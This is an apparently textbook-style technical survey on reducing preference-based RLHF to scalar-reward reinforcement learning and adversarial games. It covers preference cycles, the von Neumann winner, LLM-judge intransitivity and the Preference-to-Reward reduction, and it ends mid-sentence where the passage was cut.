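# Reducing general-preference RLHF to scalar-reward reinforcement learning and adversarial games

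## Comparisons, rewards and games: the background

Methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its outputs. Most reinforcement learning algorithms and theorems assume a reward, a number that measures how well the system has done. People are unreliable at assigning such numbers, but they can often tell which of two outputs they prefer, so the feedback usually consists of comparisons. Theorists have therefore looked for ways to convert a problem stated in comparisons into one that reward-based algorithms already solve. They either construct a reward from the comparisons or, when no such reward exists, set up a game between two players.

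### Trajectories, policies and an evaluator

The usual mathematical setting is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An episode lasts H steps. At each step h, the agent is in state s_h and takes action a_h, and a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and action. The sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is called a trajectory. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and it may depend on the whole episode so far. We write τ ~ π when τ comes from running π.

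In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a), and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward over the episode. A scalar-reward learner is any algorithm built to find such a policy from observed rewards. RLHF replaces the reward with an evaluator who says which of two trajectories is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the pipeline that became standard. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and marked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. Three processes ran in parallel: a policy generated trajectories and trained on a predicted reward; contractors compared pairs of clips from those trajectories; and a neural network, the reward predictor, was refitted to all the answers collected so far. Between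 fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback sufficed for most of the tasks, although the agent never observed the true score.

A language model answering one prompt is a much simpler case. The evaluator judges the finished response, so Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as given and the entire response as one action, instead of counting each word as an action. Theorists call this setting a contextual bandit. The episode has a single step, there are no transitions to learn, and a policy is just a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

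### The preference function and the hidden reward

Everything that comparisons can reveal is contained in the preference function

M[τ, τ'] = the probability that an evaluator prefers τ to τ'.

The probability may reflect a random draw from a population of evaluators, one evaluator whose choices vary, or both. Since one of the two outputs must win, M[τ, τ'] + M[τ', τ] = 1, and an output compared with itself scores 1/2. For a fixed prompt, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) write M as a square table with one row and one column per response.

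Preferences are utility-based if a hidden reward generates them:

M[τ, τ'] = σ(r(τ) − r(τ')).

Here r(τ) is the reward of the whole trajectory, and σ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. A link function increases with the difference and has σ(0) = 1/2, so equal rewards mean a coin flip. The most common choice is the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

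M[τ, τ'] = e^(r(τ)) / (e^(r(τ)) + e^(r(τ'))).

A reward advantage of 1 then means winning about 73% of comparisons, and an advantage of 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons can recover r at best up to an additive constant. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor with this formula, adjusted for a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random.

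The model implies that people's preferences are transitive, which is a strong assumption. If M[τ₁, τ₂] and M[τ₂, τ₃] are both at least 1/2, then r(τ₁) ≥ r(τ₂) ≥ r(τ₃), so M[τ₁, τ₃] is at least 1/2 too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this holds for every increasing link function. General preferences drop the hidden reward and allow M to be any function that satisfies the sum-to-one rule, so they can contain cycles.

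### A cycle that no reward reproduces

Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with

M[A, B] = 0.8, M[B, C] = 0.7, M[C, A] = 0.6.

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No reward r and link function could produce these numbers, because r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) can't all be true. The Bradley–Terry model gives a measure of how far off the numbers are. Under this model, the odds of winning multiply to exactly 1 around any loop, since the reward differences cancel. Here the odds are 4, 7/3 and 3/2, and their product is 14.

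An engineer can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to such data, and the software will raise no error. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit matches the sum of each response's two win rates, which is 1.2 for A (0.8 + 0.4), 0.9 for B (0.2 + 0.7) and 0.9 for C (0.3 + 0.6). So B and C receive equal rewards, A receives about 0.41 more, and the fitted model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A policy trained on this reward would always answer A, and so would lose to C 60% of the time.

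Which response the fitted reward ranks first also depends on which pairs the evaluators saw. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes this point with a different cycle, but it also applies to the cycle of A, B and C. If the comparisons of C with A are missing, the fitted reward ranks A first. It ranks B first if the missing pair is A and B, and C first if the missing pair is B and C.

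Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is consistent. In Condorcet's paradox, a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two-thirds of voters therefore prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The cycle in the A, B, C example above is stronger. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2 in any population of consistent rankers. In the example they add up to 2.1, so some evaluators' own preferences must be cyclic. Psychologists have reported such individuals since Tversky's experiments of 1969, though how common cycles are in RLHF data is a separate empirical question.

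### The game and its winner

A response that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, and it would be the natural choice. The example has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) showed that this difficulty disappears if the policy may randomize.

Extend M to policies by averaging over their outputs, so that M[π, π'] is the expected value of M[τ, τ'] when τ ~ π and τ' ~ π'. Now let two players each choose a policy. The first receives M[π, π'] and the second receives M[π', π] = 1 − M[π, π']. The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes this a two-player constant-sum game, and whatever one player gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The von Neumann winner, the name that Dudík and colleagues introduced, is a policy π* that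 forms such an equilibrium when both players use it. Equivalently,

π* maximizes min over π' of M[π, π'], and M[π*, π'] ≥ 1/2 for every π'.

With finitely many responses, a von Neumann winner always exists. Let v be the highest score the first player can guarantee against any opponent. Both players have the same options, so the second can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to at most 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two limits are equal, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. A policy that guarantees v therefore wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent. Social choice theorists had studied the same object since the 1960s as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that elects candidates by a weighted draw.

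In the example, the von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The last row of the table below is the average of the three rows above it, weighted by these probabilities.

| Policy | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| always B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| always C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 A, 1/6 B, 1/2 C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

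Against A, for instance, the mixture scores (1/3)(0.5) + (1/6)(0.2) + (1/2)(0.6) = 0.5. A policy that ties with each response also ties with every mixture of them, so no opponent can beat it.

No other policy has this property. Two von Neumann winners must tie with each other. This one uses all three responses, so any other winner would have to tie with A, B and C separately, and only these weights do that. Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 0.2 for B over C, 0.1 for C over A and 0.3 for A over B, which gives A, B and C shares in the ratio 2:1:3. Counterintuitively, if A beat B by a larger margin, the winner would play C more often and A less often.

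The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a von Neumann winner. For a policy π it is

DGap(π) = max over π' of M[π', π] − min over π' of M[π, π'],

the best opponent's score against π minus π's own worst score. The two scores belong to the same match-up and add up to 1, so the gap equals 1 minus twice the worst score. Always answering A has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For C the gap is 0.4 and for B it is 0.6. Choosing uniformly among the three brings it down to about 0.13, and only the von Neumann winner reaches zero. A policy with a gap of at most ε is an ε-approximate von Neumann winner: no opponent beats it with probability above 1/2 + ε/2.

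Work on large generative models usually changes this game slightly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, penalizes each player more as its policy moves further from a fixed reference model. Munos and colleagues do the same for language models. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique but also shifts it, so the solution of the penalized game is generally only near a von Neumann winner of the original game.

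### Where the question came from

Computer scientists have studied how to find the best of several options from noisy comparisons since at least the 1990s. Many assumptions in RLHF theory come from a later version of that problem, called dueling bandits. Its standard example is a search engine. In 2009, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, described a search company that must pick the best of K ranking methods for its users. Users can't put a number on the quality of a results page, but when the engine interleaves the results of two methods, their clicks show which method they prefer. In each round, the learner chooses two options, observes which one wins, and tries to avoid options that the best one would beat. Yue and colleagues assumed a true ordering of the options from best to worst, which rules out cycles. Six years later, Dudík and colleagues dropped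 that assumption, and one of their algorithms was already a game between two copies of a reward-based bandit algorithm, each rewarded for winning the duel.

A duel of this kind has one step. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) studied the multi-step case in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* and asked whether learning from preferences is harder than learning from rewards. It ought to be, because preferences can be worked out from rewards but not the reverse, so comparisons seem to carry less information. Earlier theoretical work used specialized algorithms for learning from preferences. Wang and colleagues instead reused existing reward-based algorithms and concluded that RLHF "may not be more difficult than standard RL", though this conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. The survey credits them as the first to study von Neumann winners in the multi-step setting, but they themselves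 cite a 2022 algorithm by Chen and colleagues that finds one from few samples, although it needs too much computation to be practical in general.

### What a reduction promises

They used a reduction, which solves one problem by calling an algorithm made for another. The reduction translates the comparisons into inputs the algorithm accepts, runs the algorithm unchanged, and translates the output back. A proof then shows that the algorithm's guarantee carries over, usually with some loss in accuracy or efficiency. In RLHF, sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment, is separate from query complexity, the number of questions put to evaluators. A reduction can therefore leave sample complexity unchanged and still require an impractical number of human judgments.

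The guarantee carries over only if the translated inputs satisfy the borrowed algorithm's assumptions. A scalar-reward learner typically assumes that the same behaviour earns the same average reward in every episode. Reward labels recovered from a hidden utility can meet this condition up to a small error. The condition fails when the reward is the chance of beating an opponent who is also learning. In the example, answering A earns 0.8 while the opponent plays B, but 0.4 after the opponent switches to C. General preferences therefore require algorithms with stronger guarantees, designed for games or for rewards that change over time.

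The source of the comparisons matters as much as their structure. With live feedback, also called online learning, the learner runs its current policy, sends pairs of outputs to an evaluator, and uses the answers to decide what to try next. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the fitted reward. In offline learning, the dataset is complete before training starts, so the algorithm gets no new trajectories or comparisons. Its guarantees then depend on what the dataset contains (its coverage) and how cautiously the algorithm treats gaps in the data (pessimism).

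Suppose a dataset holds a million comparisons of A with B and of B with C, and none of C with A. Any value of M[C, A] fits the data equally well. If the value is 0.4, A beats both B and C, and the von Neumann winner always answers A. If it is 0.6, the winner is the mixture in the table. A live learner could tell these cases apart with a hundred or so comparisons of C with A, but an offline learner cannot, however many more comparisons of the other two pairs it receives.

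## Testing the preferences and choosing what to solve for

The right reduction for a problem depends on four facts. The choice of what to solve for depends largely on whether the preferences come from a hidden reward or contain cycles and, if there is a hidden reward, on whether the engineer knows the link function. The choice of algorithm depends on whether evaluators care only about the state in which an episode ends or about the whole trajectory, and on whether the learner can ask for new comparisons or must work from a fixed dataset.

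### Cycles in people's choices

Tversky's 1969 experiments are still the standard evidence that people can have cyclic preferences. He offered students five gambles, starting with $5.00 at probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a probability 1/24 higher, down to $4.00 at probability 11/24. A wheel showed the chances without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out, and a student could reasonably take the bigger prize. The difference in odds between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles was plain, so the same student might choose the likelier one there, which would complete a cycle of all five gambles.

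Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed inclined to choose like this, and had each decide between every pair 20 times. He reported significant violations of transitivity in most of the eight. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the choices in 1985 with a more exact test, only one student's choices were still clearly cyclic. Since Tversky selected his participants for the pattern, the experiment can't show how common it is.

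The students struggled because they had to combine two criteria, prize and odds, into one choice. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) count this among the most common causes of cycles. Combining criteria can produce cycles even without human evaluators. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared every pair of language models by majority vote across three performance measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length. Cyclic majorities were widespread, although the search covered all 20 ways of picking three measures from six and counted a test subject as cyclic if any of the 20 produced a cycle.

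### Cycles in language-model judgments

Developers often replace human evaluators with a language model that picks the better of two outputs, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. Its comparisons are inexpensive, so researchers can compare every pair and count the cycles. For comparison, a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because the three comparisons in a triple have eight possible outcomes and two of them are cycles.

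In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare three models' answers to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark, taking every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21–23% regardless of the differences in quality, which is close to what coin flipping would produce. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences reversed much less often, but it produced some cycles even on instructions where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap.

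Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for training, because a policy answers one prompt at a time, and a cycle among the responses to one prompt matters even if it disappears in the average.

Later judges produce cycles less often. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four models on machine-written summaries and found cycles in 0.8–4.1% of triples. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and for one document the rate reached 30.4%. The cycles concentrate on documents whose summaries differ only subtly, which the paper takes as evidence that they are not random noise. But noise would concentrate there too, since a judge's answer is closest to random when the two summaries are almost equally good.

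*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) evaluates an automatic judge called JEV on replications of political science studies. JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) formed cycles. The paper also tests a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Preferences generated by a hidden reward meet this condition because the reward gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The condition held in only 80.2% of the 11,841 ordered triples, while A beat C at least half the time in 98.4%. Small errors in the estimated probabilities may explain some of the failures. Still, preferences can be free of cycles and fit no reward function, so a low cycle count is not enough to justify a reward model.

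### Telling a cycle from noise

With one comparison per pair, counting cycles takes a single formula, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, take from a classical test of judges' reliability. If there are n items and item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, then

number of cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples. The second term counts the triples without a cycle, since each of them has exactly one item that beats the other two.

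But this number includes cycles that arise by chance as well as real ones. An evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with M[A, B] = M[B, C] = 0.6 and therefore M[A, C] ≈ 0.69, gives a cyclic set of answers 22% of the time when asked once about each pair. The evaluator from the background section, whose preferences really are cyclic (0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 around the loop), does so 36% of the time, so one round of questions can hardly tell the two apart.

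Repeating the questions helps because it shows whether cycles occur more often in one direction. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are equally likely whatever the rewards, because the odds around a loop multiply to 1. For the cyclic evaluator the product is 14, so "A over B, B over C, C over A" appears 14 times as often as its reverse. A lopsided count is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry. It doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic, because a hidden reward with a different link function can also produce a lopsided count.

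Proving a cycle requires showing that all three win probabilities around it exceed 1/2. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 1/2 is about 0.5/√n. An observed rate of 60% is therefore two standard errors above 1/2 after 100 comparisons, but a rate of 52% needs 2,500. The pair with the win rate closest to 1/2 needs the most comparisons. An engineer who searches thousands of triples will also find some that look cyclic by chance, and should retest those on fresh comparisons.

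Repeating a comparison can be misleading when the judge is a language model. At temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, a judge gives nearly the same answer every time, errors included. A judge that always favours the first response shown would produce a perfect cycle if A came first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not expose this bias, but showing each pair in both orders would. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44%. Cycles that depend on near-ties are especially suspect. When JEV gave its chosen option a probability below 0.5, swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of pairs; above 0.95, it changed the winner in none of 12,103 pairs.

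Pokharel and colleagues suggest another way to tell real cycles from noise. In their Bradley–Terry simulation, the share of cyclic triples shrinks as the number of items grows. The share stayed constant when three small language models ranked households for housing aid and patients for emergency care. This contrast is weaker evidence of real cycles than it seems, because the items were added differently. In the simulation, each new item extends the quality scale by another step, so most triples become easy to rank. For the language models, the researchers used random subsets of a fixed pool. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the pool, so the expected share is the same at every subset size for any judge, including one that follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

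Some methods assume that a true ranking exists instead of testing for one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as measurement errors and filters out the comparisons that cause them. The paper acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences when the cycles are genuine. An engineer who filters a dataset this way before testing it has already chosen to solve for a scalar reward.

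Even a genuine cycle may not matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cycle can occur among weak responses while one response, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. The von Neumann winner then always gives that response. The share of prompts with no Condorcet winner is therefore a more useful statistic than the share with cycles. On 100 prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that having the judge assess each checklist item separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced both shares but eliminated neither.

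It also helps to know how strong the cyclic part is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a result from game theory to split the log-odds of winning into two parts:

ln(M[τ, τ'] / M[τ', τ]) = f(τ) − f(τ') + c(τ, τ').

The score f(τ) is the average log-odds of τ against all outputs, and c is the remainder, which averages to zero for each output. In the A, B, C example, f is 0.33 for A, −0.15 for C and −0.18 for B, while c is 0.88 at every step around the loop. Based on the scores alone, A would beat each of the others about 62% of the time, whereas based on the cyclic part alone, each response would beat the next about 71% of the time. A reward model would discard the cyclic part, even though it is the stronger of the two.

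### A higher average that loses most comparisons

If a hidden reward exists, it might seem that the policy with the highest expected reward must also be the von Neumann winner. That can be false even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose episodes end in outcomes with rewards 10, 0 and −1. Action a yields 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Action b always yields 0. The mean reward of a is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, against 0 for b, so a scalar-reward learner chooses a. But

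M[a, b] = 0.2 σ(10) + 0.8 σ(−1) ≈ 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.415.

Action a loses 58.5% of comparisons, and the von Neumann winner always plays b.

The conflict arises because the logistic curve flattens out. A reward advantage of 10 raises the chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, and a larger advantage could add almost nothing. A disadvantage of 1 lowers the chance to 27% and occurs four times as often. With a linear link function, the win rate would depend only on the difference in mean reward, and the conflict would vanish. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so if all the rewards were a hundred times smaller, *a* would win about 50.3% of comparisons and both targets would favour it.

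Both answers are defensible. If the numbers measure something that adds up over many episodes, such as money, choosing b gives up 1.2 per episode. If each episode serves a different person, choosing a leaves 80% of them worse off than b would. Maximizing the mean also relies on knowing the link function, since without it we may not be able to tell from the comparisons which action has the higher mean.

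The conflict requires randomness that the policy can't control. With deterministic transitions, a policy can choose the highest-reward trajectory and get it every time. That trajectory beats every other at least half the time under any increasing link function, so the reward optimum is also a von Neumann winner, as Wang and colleagues note. In the lottery, no action guarantees the 10. The conflict doesn't arise when a language model answers a single prompt, because the model can give any response it chooses. It can arise in longer tasks, where the outcome also depends on a user's replies or web search results.

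### For and against the von Neumann winner

The main argument for the von Neumann winner is that it exists even when there is no reward to maximize. Wang and colleagues add an argument from social choice theory. According to a 2016 result by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, the von Neumann winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency axioms. One of them, population-consistency, requires that if two groups of evaluators would each choose the same policy, the combined group should choose it too. The von Neumann winner satisfies this axiom because a policy that wins at least half its comparisons in both groups also does so in the pooled data.

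Composition-consistency concerns near-duplicates, which matter for language models because one answer has many paraphrases. We can add two copies of C to the A, B, C example. They tie with C and with each other, and do exactly as well as C against A and B. The von Neumann winner still plays A a third of the time and B a sixth, and the three versions of C share the remaining half. But a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair switches from ranking A first to ranking B first, even though B still loses to A 80% of the time. The ranking changes because B does well against C, and the copies add more comparisons that B tends to win.

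Critics object that the von Neumann winner may have to randomize. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this is undesirable in applications that need consistent, decisive answers, and a company may not want its model to give two customers different advice because of a weighted draw. In the example, though, a model that always gives the best single response, A, loses to C 60% of the time.

The other main objection is that the von Neumann winner ignores how strongly people feel, except where this affects the probability of winning. In the lottery, an outcome worth 10 counts for little more than one worth 5. Switching to a reward model only partly solves this. If 51% of evaluators slightly prefer response X and 49% find it offensive, X beats the alternative, and a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to those comparisons also favours X, because the comparisons don't record how much each person cared.

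### Two rival targets

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomization by letting the players move in turn. A leader gives a response, and a follower sees it and answers with the response that beats it most often. The solution is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Since the follower sees the actual response, the leader gains nothing by randomizing, and a deterministic solution always exists if there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model. The leader picks the response with the highest win rate against its own strongest opponent. In the example this is A, and the follower replies with C.

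The follower can also revise answers. Suppose three equal groups of users have the rankings of Condorcet's paradox, and a user keeps asking for new answers until their favourite appears. The von Neumann winner draws uniformly, so it produces the favourite within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. The leader and follower together reach 67% and 100%, because the follower moves to the next answer in the cycle each time. In an experiment with a small language model, judged by a learned preference model rather than people, the leader's answers tied with those of a policy trained towards the Nash equilibrium, and the follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time.

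Zhang and colleagues address the case where the judge scores several criteria separately, with no agreed way to combine the scores. Suppose response X is always more accurate than Y, and Y is always shorter than X. A policy that mixes them equally wins only 25% of accuracy comparisons against X and 25% of brevity comparisons against Y. No policy can guarantee more than 25% on both criteria. But a player who knows the opponent's mixture can copy it and score 50% on each. The order of play therefore matters, so von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer applies, and neither does the proof that some policy can always guarantee a 50% win rate.

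The maximum-entropy Blackwell winner is the policy with the best score on its worst criterion against its worst opponent, where the opponent is penalized for moving away from a reference model. With one criterion, it becomes the von Neumann winner as the penalty approaches zero. When the penalty is very large, the opponent is just the reference model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model towards this target and raised its score on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark from 42.4 to 49.2, compared with 44.2 for a version that used one overall verdict. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, however, the single-verdict version scored slightly higher, with 38.2 against 37.6.

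### From the target to a reduction

Once the target is the von Neumann winner, the choice of algorithm depends on what evaluators look at. In Wang and colleagues' example of a robot that cleans a kitchen, if people judge only how the kitchen looks at the end, the reward can depend on the final state alone, and existing algorithms for changing rewards apply. If people also mind that the robot broke a plate and threw it away, they can judge two identical kitchens differently. Adding the full history to the state would fix this in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An engineer can test whether the history matters by showing evaluators pairs of trajectories that end in the same state. If only the final state matters, neither trajectory should win more than half the time.

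A fixed dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot be checked for preference cycles within a prompt, because a cycle requires at least three responses. The choice between a reward and a game then has to rest on evidence from outside the dataset.

The table gives a target and a reduction for each of the main cases. It includes a hidden reward with an unknown link only for random transitions, because the two targets coincide when transitions are deterministic.

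| Preferences | Evaluators judge | Feedback | Solve for | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward, known link | final state or whole trajectory | live | reward optimum | recover reward labels for a scalar-reward learner |
| Hidden reward, unknown link, random transitions | final state or whole trajectory | live | von Neumann winner | same as for cycles |
| Cycles | final state | live | von Neumann winner | game between two learners built for changing rewards |
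| Cycles | whole trajectory | live | von Neumann winner | game over trajectories, or one policy trained against itself |
| Hidden reward, known link | final state or whole trajectory | fixed dataset | reward optimum | scalar reward with pessimism |
| Cycles | final state or whole trajectory | fixed dataset | von Neumann winner | game with pessimism |

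## Recovering reward labels when a hidden utility exists

A scalar-reward learner needs a number for each output, but an evaluator supplies only wins and losses. If a hidden reward generates the comparisons, a reduction can score each win as 1 and each loss as 0 and use those scores as rewards. It can also collect many outcomes and estimate the hidden reward from them. Using the outcomes directly is simpler, but it can favour the wrong policy when the link function is nonlinear and the environment is random.

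### Wins and losses as bandit rewards

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, used outcomes directly in the one-step case. In each round, the learner shows a user two options, left and right, with hidden utilities u and v between 0 and 1. The user picks one, and the learner sees only the pick. Their proofs assume a linear link function:

probability that the user picks the right option = (1 + v − u)/2.

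The regret in each round is the best option's utility minus the average utility of the two options shown, so the learner reaches zero regret only by showing the best option twice. The user's answer then carries no information, because the user is equally likely to pick either copy.

An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses one option per round and observes its reward. Suppose it chooses the right-hand option in each comparison and receives 1 if that option wins. If the left-hand option never changed, this would be a standard bandit problem, because the expected reward would increase linearly with the right-hand option's mean utility. But a poor left-hand option would add to the regret in every round, so it has to improve over time, without changing so often that the algorithm's rewards become unstable.

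Doubler solves this by dividing the rounds into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. A bandit algorithm that restarts at the beginning of each epoch chooses the right option. The left option is a random draw from the options that the algorithm chose in the previous epoch. Because the left side's strategy is fixed within an epoch, the algorithm's guarantee applies. The left side has the same average regret as the algorithm's choices in the previous epoch, but over twice as many rounds, so its total regret is about twice as large.

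If the bandit algorithm's regret after T rounds grows like √T or another power of T, Doubler's regret grows at the same rate, because the last few epochs account for most of the total. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like log T, the earlier epochs matter too, and Doubler's regret grows like (log T)². Doubler also works with infinitely many options, such as vectors whose utility is a linear function of their coordinates. It has to store the choices from the previous epoch, or just their average in the linear case.

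When there are finitely many options, MultiSBM avoids the extra logarithm by running a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each option. In each round, the left option's copy chooses the right option and receives the outcome of the comparison. The right option then becomes the left option in the next round. Because each copy always has the same left option, the reward distribution for each of its choices stays the same.

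Ailon and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, MultiSBM's regret is comparable to that of a single copy of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, rather than K times as large for K options. Whenever a copy chooses the best option, that option becomes the left option in the next round, and its own copy makes the next choice. As the copies improve, the best option's copy is used in more of the rounds and ends up accounting for most of the regret. The proof needs an algorithm that very rarely overplays a poor option, not just one with low average regret. UCB meets this condition if its confidence intervals are made slightly wider.

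In simulations with six options and up to 32,000 rounds, MultiSBM and a specialized algorithm called Interleaved Filter performed best among the methods with proven guarantees. Sparring, a reduction in which two bandit algorithms play each other, outperformed both in every scenario, but Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for it in this setting.

Conversely, an algorithm for duels can solve an ordinary bandit problem by trying both options in turn and simulating the user's choice with a biased coin, with at most twice the regret. With a linear link, comparisons are therefore about as useful as rewards, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

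### The Preference-to-Reward interface

With a logistic link, maximizing the win rate can fail to maximize the mean reward. In the lottery from the previous section, action a has the higher mean reward, but a learner that received 1 for each win against b and 0 for each loss would learn to choose b. To maximize the mean reward, the learner needs to estimate r(τ) for each trajectory by inverting the link function.

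Wang and colleagues recover reward labels with a procedure called the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R), which sits between the learner and the evaluator. The learner submits a trajectory and receives a numerical label, as if the environment had a reward. P2R requires a known link function σ and a class R of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, r*. The reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and H, so the difference between the rewards of two trajectories lies between −H and H. The slope of σ must be at least some α > 0 over this range.

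The procedure works as follows:

1. Put every candidate from R into a confidence set B. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as the reference for all comparisons.
2. When the learner submits a trajectory τ, check whether τ already has a label. If so, return that label.
3. Otherwise, measure how much the candidates in B disagree about τ. The disagreement is the maximum, over all r and r' in B, of [r(τ) − r(τ₀)] − [r'(τ) − r'(τ₀)].
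4. If the disagreement is below a tolerance 2ε₀, choose any r in B and return r(τ) − r(τ₀). The evaluator does nothing.
5. If the disagreement is larger, have the evaluator compare τ with τ₀ m times, and let ō be the share of comparisons that τ wins. The label r̂ is the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to ō.
6. Add τ and r̂ to the list of measured trajectories. Remove from B every candidate whose squared errors on that list, (r(τ) − r(τ₀) − r̂)², add up to more than a threshold β. Return r̂.

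For the logistic link, step 5 amounts to r̂ = ln(ō/(1 − ō)). If τ wins 95% of its comparisons with τ₀, its label is about 2.9. If it wins all of them, the formula gives infinity, so the label is H.

Each label is a trajectory's reward minus r*(τ₀), the reward of the reference trajectory τ₀. Subtracting the same constant from every trajectory's reward doesn't change which policy is best. The reference has to stay fixed, because labels measured against different references would have different zero points.

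The m answers also have to be independent. A language-model judge at temperature zero would give nearly the same answer every time, so ō would be close to 0 or 1 and the label close to −H or H, even if the two trajectories were almost equally good.

### The guarantee

The labels are never exact, so the learner must tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues call a learner g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward label is wrong by up to g(ε). An ε-optimal policy is one whose expected reward is within ε of the best. In a tabular problem, which has a small finite number of states and actions, every learner is robust to errors of ε/(4H) per step. Over H steps, these errors change the value of any policy by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong labels is therefore within ε of the best under the true ones.

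The number of trajectories that P2R has to measure depends on how quickly the candidate rewards can be told apart. The eluder dimension captures this. Consider a sequence of trajectories τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ, and suppose that for some ε' ≥ ε and every i, the class contains two functions f and g with

√( Σ_{j<i} (f(τⱼ) − g(τⱼ))² ) ≤ ε' and |f(τᵢ) − g(τᵢ)| ≥ ε'.

In other words, f and g nearly agree on everything earlier in the sequence but clearly disagree on the next trajectory. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence. It is roughly the number of times a learner can make a clearly wrong prediction before it knows the function. It is about n for a table of n unrelated numbers, because knowing some entries doesn't help predict the others. It is also about n, up to a logarithmic factor, for a linear function of n features.

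Let d be the eluder dimension of the candidate class at scale ε₀, after adding to the class every version of a candidate shifted by a constant. Comparisons can't distinguish these versions. Suppose that a g(ε)-robust learner needs C(ε, δ) episodes to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues sets

ε₀ = g(ε)/2, β = ε₀²/4, and m of order d ln(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²).

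The same learner, running on P2R's labels, then finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

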